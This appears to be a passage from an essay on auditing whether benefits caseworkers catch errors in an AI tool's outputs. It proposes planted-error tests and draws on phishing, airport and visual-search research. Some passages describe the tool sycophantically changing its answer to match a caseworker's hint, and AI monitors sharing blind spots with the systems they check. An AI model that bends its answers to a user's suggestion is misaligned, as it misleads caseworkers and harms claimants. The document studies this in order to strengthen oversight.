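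The framework also tracks review times and how often reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's. Both are useful as warning signs, but a long review time doesn't prove a careful review, because a caseworker can leave a file open without reading it.

The table leaves out staff confidence because it is poor evidence of skill. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new screen for reviewing the work of AI agents. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

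### What simulated phishing shows about attendance and quizzes

Many employers already test staff with fake phishing emails, which imitate messages criminals use to steal passwords, and record who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of such tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organization.

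Every employee also had to take an online security course once a year. The researchers found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the course and how often they clicked on fake links. If the course had a protective effect that faded, those who had just taken it should have clicked less often than those who were overdue. An auditor who looked only at attendance would have seen a fairly well-trained workforce, because 83.7% of employees were up to date with the course on average, but 56% clicked on at least one fake link over the eight months.

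Employees who clicked saw a training page straight away, except for a control group, who saw an error message. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Over half of visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds.

Quizzes would have shown better results. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which security training raised quiz scores, but after four or five months people did no better than before the training. In another study, the improvement disappeared after a month. An office that tests caseworkers on the afternoon of the course will measure their awareness when it is highest.

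The difficulty of the test mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of employees fell for an email about their Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about a change in vacation policy. A company could therefore make its training look effective by sending the vacation email before it and the password email after it. The benefits office could do the same by planting subtle omissions in the files before the course and absurd salaries after it. To compare results over time, an auditor needs equally difficult files in both rounds. To credit the course with any improvement, the auditor also needs a comparison group that hasn't taken it.

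Few offices are large enough for such a comparison. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. With forty caseworkers, the office can't establish that its course caused a modest improvement, but it can estimate how many errors its staff catch now.

Phishing is also an imperfect comparison. An employee sees a suspicious email in passing, but checking the tool's output is the caseworker's job, so training might help her more. The trial is better evidence about attendance records than about what a good course for caseworkers could achieve.

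### Published audit questions

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, offer a list of 488 questions for companies that build hiring tools and have to comply with the AI Act. Researchers in Pisa developed it with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Six of the questions concern Article 14(4)(b), the clause on automation bias:

- Which design choices reduce automation bias?
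- Do specific measures reduce over-reliance, such as showing several options instead of one prediction?
- What information does the overseer receive to counter the bias?
- Does the interface support effective oversight?
- Does more than one person oversee each case, and what happens when they disagree?
- Do overseers know what risks automation bias may pose to the people affected?

Most of these questions concern the system's design, which is reasonable because Article 14 binds the provider. Only the last is about what overseers know, and a company could answer it with a slide from its course. Other questions in the list cover whether overseers have received documentation or training and how the system logs overrides. A question under Article 13 about how the provider verifies that users interpret the output correctly comes closer to a test, but its example is a survey.

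An auditor could also ask how many wrong outputs the office planted in the past six months, how many of those overseers rejected, and how many correct outputs they rejected as well.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with experiments in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* One sample checklist item is that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". An organization could tick that box after just sending an email. Experiments show whether oversight works, but they are expensive, require expertise in psychology, and may produce results that don't carry over to another workplace. As a compromise, the researchers suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results aren't clear enough.

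That order makes sense for a regulator with thousands of companies to supervise, but less so for the benefits office, where forty people do nearly the same task thousands of times a year and there are plenty of old files. A small test there may take less work than completing a long checklist properly.

Audits will probably rely mainly on checklists, because these are already available. Spain's AESIA has published a guide to human oversight under Article 14. According to Alston Privacy, the agency's series of guides also includes 13 spreadsheets of checklists.

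### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organization manages AI, and an outside body can certify that an organization follows it. Velasco and colleagues credit the standard with establishing the practice of recording staff competence, and they consider these records the evidence that each of their training tiers needs.

The clause on competence requires an organization to determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, and to make sure they have it through education, training or experience. Where the organization takes steps to build competence, it must evaluate whether they worked and keep evidence. An auditor could reasonably ask how the benefits office knows that its course worked. A seeded-error test would be a good answer, but the standard doesn't prescribe one, so a certifier might accept a quiz.

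The clause on awareness requires staff to know the organization's AI policy, how they contribute to managing AI well, and what happens if they don't meet the requirements. A caseworker could know all this without having heard of automation bias or sycophancy. So a certificate under the standard is weak evidence that staff can recognize a wrong output.

### A seeded-error test for the benefits office

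US medical laboratories already have to pass tests of this kind. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), they must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patient samples, or face sanctions.

The benefits office could build its test from closed files where the right decision is no longer disputed. A supervisor attaches a wrong summary or recommendation to some files and a correct one to others. Two experienced colleagues check that the documents in each file are enough to tell whether the attachment is correct. The files then enter the ordinary queue under invented names. Caseworkers know that these tests happen, but not when.

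Suppose that in a first trial the staff reject or correct 16 of 20 wrong outputs, a detection rate of 80%. Another 20 files might have given a different result, so the office should report a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of wrong outputs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 16 out of 20, it runs from about 58% to 92%. The staff may be missing two errors in five or only one in twelve. If they caught 160 out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

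To reach 200, the supervisor could give each of the forty caseworkers ten planted files over three months, five with wrong outputs and five with correct ones. At 12 minutes per file, this takes each caseworker two hours.

The formula assumes that the 200 results are independent, but results from the same person tend to resemble each other. A caseworker who never opens attachments will miss every omission for the same reason, so her fifth miss reveals little that her first didn't. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

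n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of wrong outputs per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, forty caseworkers with five wrong outputs each provide as much information as 143 independent results, and the interval widens slightly, to between 73% and 86%. Ten caseworkers with twenty each would also produce 200 results, but these would be worth only 69, and the interval would run from 69% to 88%. The office therefore learns more about its staff by testing many people briefly than by testing a few at length.

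*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports that a language model found planted flaws in 69 of 72 attempts, three on each of 24 medical prediction models. Because the three attempts on each model always agreed, the paper counts them as 24 results instead of 72, which gives an interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

If all forty caseworkers in an office reviewed the same five wrong outputs, the office would learn a lot about whether staff catch those five errors and little about whether they catch others. The office should test many different errors and report the results for each type, because an average can hide a gap. For example, staff who caught all 120 errors of other types but only 40 of 80 omissions would score 80% overall.

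The supervisor should also read the reasons. A caseworker might correctly reject a summary just because she dislikes its tone, without noticing the invented job.

### Why the detection rate is not enough

Two reviewers who each reject 80% of wrong outputs have the same detection rate. But if the first also rejects 10% of correct outputs and the second rejects 50%, the second is much worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

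Psychologists measure this ability with d-prime, also called sensitivity. They convert both rates to z-scores, which express a percentage as a distance from the middle of the bell curve, and subtract one from the other:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

For the first reviewer this is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. For the second it is 0.84 − 0, or 0.84. A reviewer who rejected right and wrong outputs equally often would score zero.

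The formula doesn't work if someone catches every error, because the z-score of 100% is infinite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a common correction that replaces a perfect score with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. A caseworker who caught 20 out of 20 would get a score of 97.5%.

Even a good d-prime doesn't prove that a reviewer improves decisions. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. The first reviewer misses 10 of the wrong ones and rejects 95 correct ones. If each of those 95 rejections led to a wrong decision, she would make 105 mistakes, while accepting everything would cause 50. The second reviewer would make 485. In practice, many rejections only lead to a second look, which takes time but harms nobody. An auditor therefore needs to know both rates, how often the tool is wrong, and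 what happens after a rejection.

### Why people miss rare errors

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%. Participants then missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%.

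Caruso and colleagues combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people became much more reluctant to say that a target was there, with no significant change in their ability to distinguish targets from other things. Radiologists and airport screeners were not reliably less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated.

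Suppose the first reviewer becomes more reluctant to object in live work and rejects only 2% of correct outputs instead of 10%. With the same d-prime of 2.12, she would catch about 53% of the wrong ones instead of 80%. In 1,000 files with 50 wrong recommendations, she would miss about 24 and wrongly reject 19, a total of 43 mistakes instead of 105. The shift isn't simply carelessness, since it reduces her total mistakes. But she would miss about 24 wrong recommendations instead of 10, and the reviewer is there to protect the claimants harmed by them.

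A classroom test in which half the outputs are wrong therefore tends to overstate how often staff catch errors in their normal work. This is the main reason to spread the planted files over three months. If a caseworker handles 300 real files in that time, her five planted errors make up less than 2% of her work. Most of the research is on images, such as X-rays or letters on a screen, so the effect could be smaller or larger for people who read case files.

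Planted errors may also make people more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that was present in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and showed the students where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. They hardly ever reported a T that wasn't there. But in a second experiment with two different targets, the benefit depended on how often the extra displays contained the same target. Planting only invented facts may therefore not make staff better at noticing omissions.

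Planting errors isn't always the best way to help staff catch real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Having a second person read every benefits file would be expensive, but it might be worth it for refusals.

Caseworkers need to know which planted errors they missed, but confirming after every ordinary file that the tool was right could make them less alert. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because they were repeatedly told there had been nothing to find.

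### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Airports have run seeded-error tests on a large scale for years. During screening, the X-ray system occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. The EU requires extra training for officers whose results fall below a threshold.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The fakes appeared in 2.9% of bags.

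The results are some guide to real performance. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their luggage, and the researchers compared about 1,200 of these covert tests with the same officers' results on fake images. An officer who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But officers caught only 79% of the smuggled items, which was lower than their average for the fakes. Similarly, a caseworker who catches 90% of planted errors probably catches less than 90% of real ones.

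One officer's score is much less informative than the average for the whole airport. The researchers measured reliability, the share of the differences between officers' scores that comes from skill rather than chance. About 100 fake images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the officer, and reaching that level took an average of 214 images per officer.

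Reliability changes with the length of a test according to the Spearman–Brown formula,

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

where r₁ is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new test is. In the first six months at the airport, officers needed 93 images for a reliability of 0.7. For a test of 20 images, k is 20/93 and the reliability falls to about 0.33. If caseworkers resembled those officers, two thirds of the differences between their scores on a 20-error test would be luck.

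A strict pass mark would therefore be unfair to individuals. If the office required 16 out of 20, a caseworker who really catches 80% of errors would fail 37% of the time, and one who catches only 70% would pass 24% of the time. The office should repeat the test before barring anyone from signing decisions.

The airport's results also show that such tests become less useful over time. Officers' scores on the fakes rose to around 90%, perhaps because they improved or because they recognised the images. Either way, there was less difference between officers to measure, and by the last six months the system needed 189 images for a reliability of 0.7. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, officers at an international airport thought about a third of the fakes looked unrealistic. The benefits office should stop using easy files and check that planted summaries have the same length, layout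 and style as real ones.

The airport's system also recorded no usable false alarm rate, because officers reject many bags for good reasons, such as a large bottle of water. The office can measure its false alarm rate by planting correct outputs as well.

### A sycophancy test for staff

A planted error tests whether caseworkers notice a wrong answer. Sycophancy requires a different test, because the model's answer depends on how the caseworker words the question.

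The office could reuse the conversations from the supervisor's test, in which the tool's answer changed with the hint in 8 of 20 closed files.

A caseworker receives the two saved conversations for a file, along with the file itself, and has to prepare a decision. In one, a colleague wrote that the €900 deposit looked like undeclared income, and the tool agreed. In the other, the colleague wrote that it looked like a loan, and the tool agreed with that too. The supervisor then checks whether the caseworker:

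- noticed that the answer had changed
- linked the change to the hint
- settled the matter with a document, such as the brother's letter

The 12 stable pairs serve as controls. A caseworker who claims that the tool changed its answer to match the hint in every file has learned the warning but not how to tell when it applies. A caseworker who flags 6 of the 8 changes and 3 of the 12 stable pairs has a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%. Eight pairs are too few to judge one person, so the office should combine results across its staff. It should also include a few pairs in which the second conversation mentions a new document, because the tool should change its answer in those cases.

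A caseworker can easily spot the change when she sees both conversations. At her desk, she normally sees only the answer to her own question, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people called a sycophantic model objective about as often as they did a non-sycophantic one. A harder test therefore gives her a file with a colleague's note that the claimant is "probably hiding something" and lets her use a test copy of the tool freely. The chat log shows whether she passed the suspicion on to the tool, and whether she asked again neutrally or opened the letter before deciding. She might fail this test even if she did well with the paired conversations.

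With the saved conversations, every caseworker sees the same answers, while a live model may respond differently each time. But the conversations go out of date when the supplier changes the model. Nobody seems to have validated a test like this, so an office should use it to find out what to teach, not to decide who keeps their job.

### Protecting claimants and staff

Planted errors can hurt real people if their effects aren't contained. At the airport, the system immediately shows the officer whether the threat was fake, and the officer then has to examine the bag again without the fake threat. The benefits office needs a similar safeguard. Planted files should belong to invented claimants, and the software should block any payment or letter that results from them. The supervisor should never put a wrong recommendation into a real claimant's open file, because a caseworker who missed it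 would sign a wrongful refusal. If the software can't block the results, the office should run the test on a separate copy of the tool, even though staff will then know it is a test.

The re-examination also matters because test results may falsely reassure staff. Buser and colleagues note that officers who encounter threats only as fakes may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fake. Similarly, a caseworker who has found the planted error may relax for the rest of the afternoon.

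The tests also delay real claims, because ten planted files for each of forty caseworkers take 80 hours of working time in total.

Employees' test results are personal data, so the GDPR applies to them in the EU. The office needs a legal basis and a clear purpose, and should delete individual results once it no longer needs them. Consent is a weak basis because employees can hardly refuse their employer. In Germany, works councils, which represent a company's employees, have a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. Staff councils in public offices have similar rights, so a benefits office there would have to negotiate before it logged which documents caseworkers open or searched their chats for hints. The AI Act also lists evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use of AI, so an office that used a language model to grade its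 caseworkers might then have a second high-risk system.

The hospital phishing trial had useful safeguards. Employees knew that tests took place, the employer assured them the results would not affect their employment, and the outside researchers received only anonymous data. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. Penalties may make people try harder, but they also give them a reason to warn each other about planted files. Ho and colleagues cite research in which phishing tests caused stress and made employees tired of warnings, although other employees welcomed the practice.

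The benefits office could sensibly give individual results to the caseworker and her trainer, and only team results to managers and auditors. An office that requires caseworkers to show their skill before they sign decisions needs an exception, because someone must know who has passed. It can limit the exception to the practice files and keep the tests in live work anonymous.

### Who should audit

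A team leader is a poor choice of auditor because she answers for the number of files her team closes, and careful checking slows that work. The office's internal auditors are more independent, but the ICO's audit toolkit warns that relying on internal audits can leave blind spots and suggests considering external audits. The tool's supplier knows the tool's errors best, but also has the strongest motive to plant errors that are easy to catch.

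Regulators can also carry out these audits. The ICO has audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools with their consent, and its report includes a chapter on human reviews. In the EU, market surveillance authorities can enforce the literacy duty, but Article 4 doesn't require employers to have test results to show them.

Perhaps the best solution is to divide the task. An outside auditor, ideally with some training in psychology, chooses the errors and keeps the answer key. The office runs the test, and the staff council sees the method in advance. A language model could write the planted summaries cheaply, but it shouldn't be the only judge of whether those summaries are wrong, because, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns, AI monitors may share blind spots with the AI they check.

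The same paper proposes measuring the whole chain of checks by counting how many planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This is the figure that matters to a claimant. If caseworkers miss 20% of errors and a team leader catches half of those, 10% would reach a claimant. More would get through if the team leader tended to overlook the same errors as the caseworkers, so the auditor should follow each planted error through every check instead of multiplying the rates.

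No test can cover failures that nobody has thought of. Planted errors also work only where the right answer is clear, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it often isn't. If a deposit could reasonably count as either a loan or income, the supervisor would have to leave that file out of the test, even though a tool's advice may well have the most influence on such files.

An auditor can still measure that influence without knowing the right answer. The auditor gives half of the caseworkers a disputed file with a recommendation to refuse, and the other half the same file with a recommendation to grant. If 70% of the first group refuse the claim and only 30% of the second do, the recommendation has shifted the refusal rate by 40 percentage points. This figure measures the tool's influence, but it doesn't prove automation bias, because some deference may be reasonable when the tool is usually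 right.
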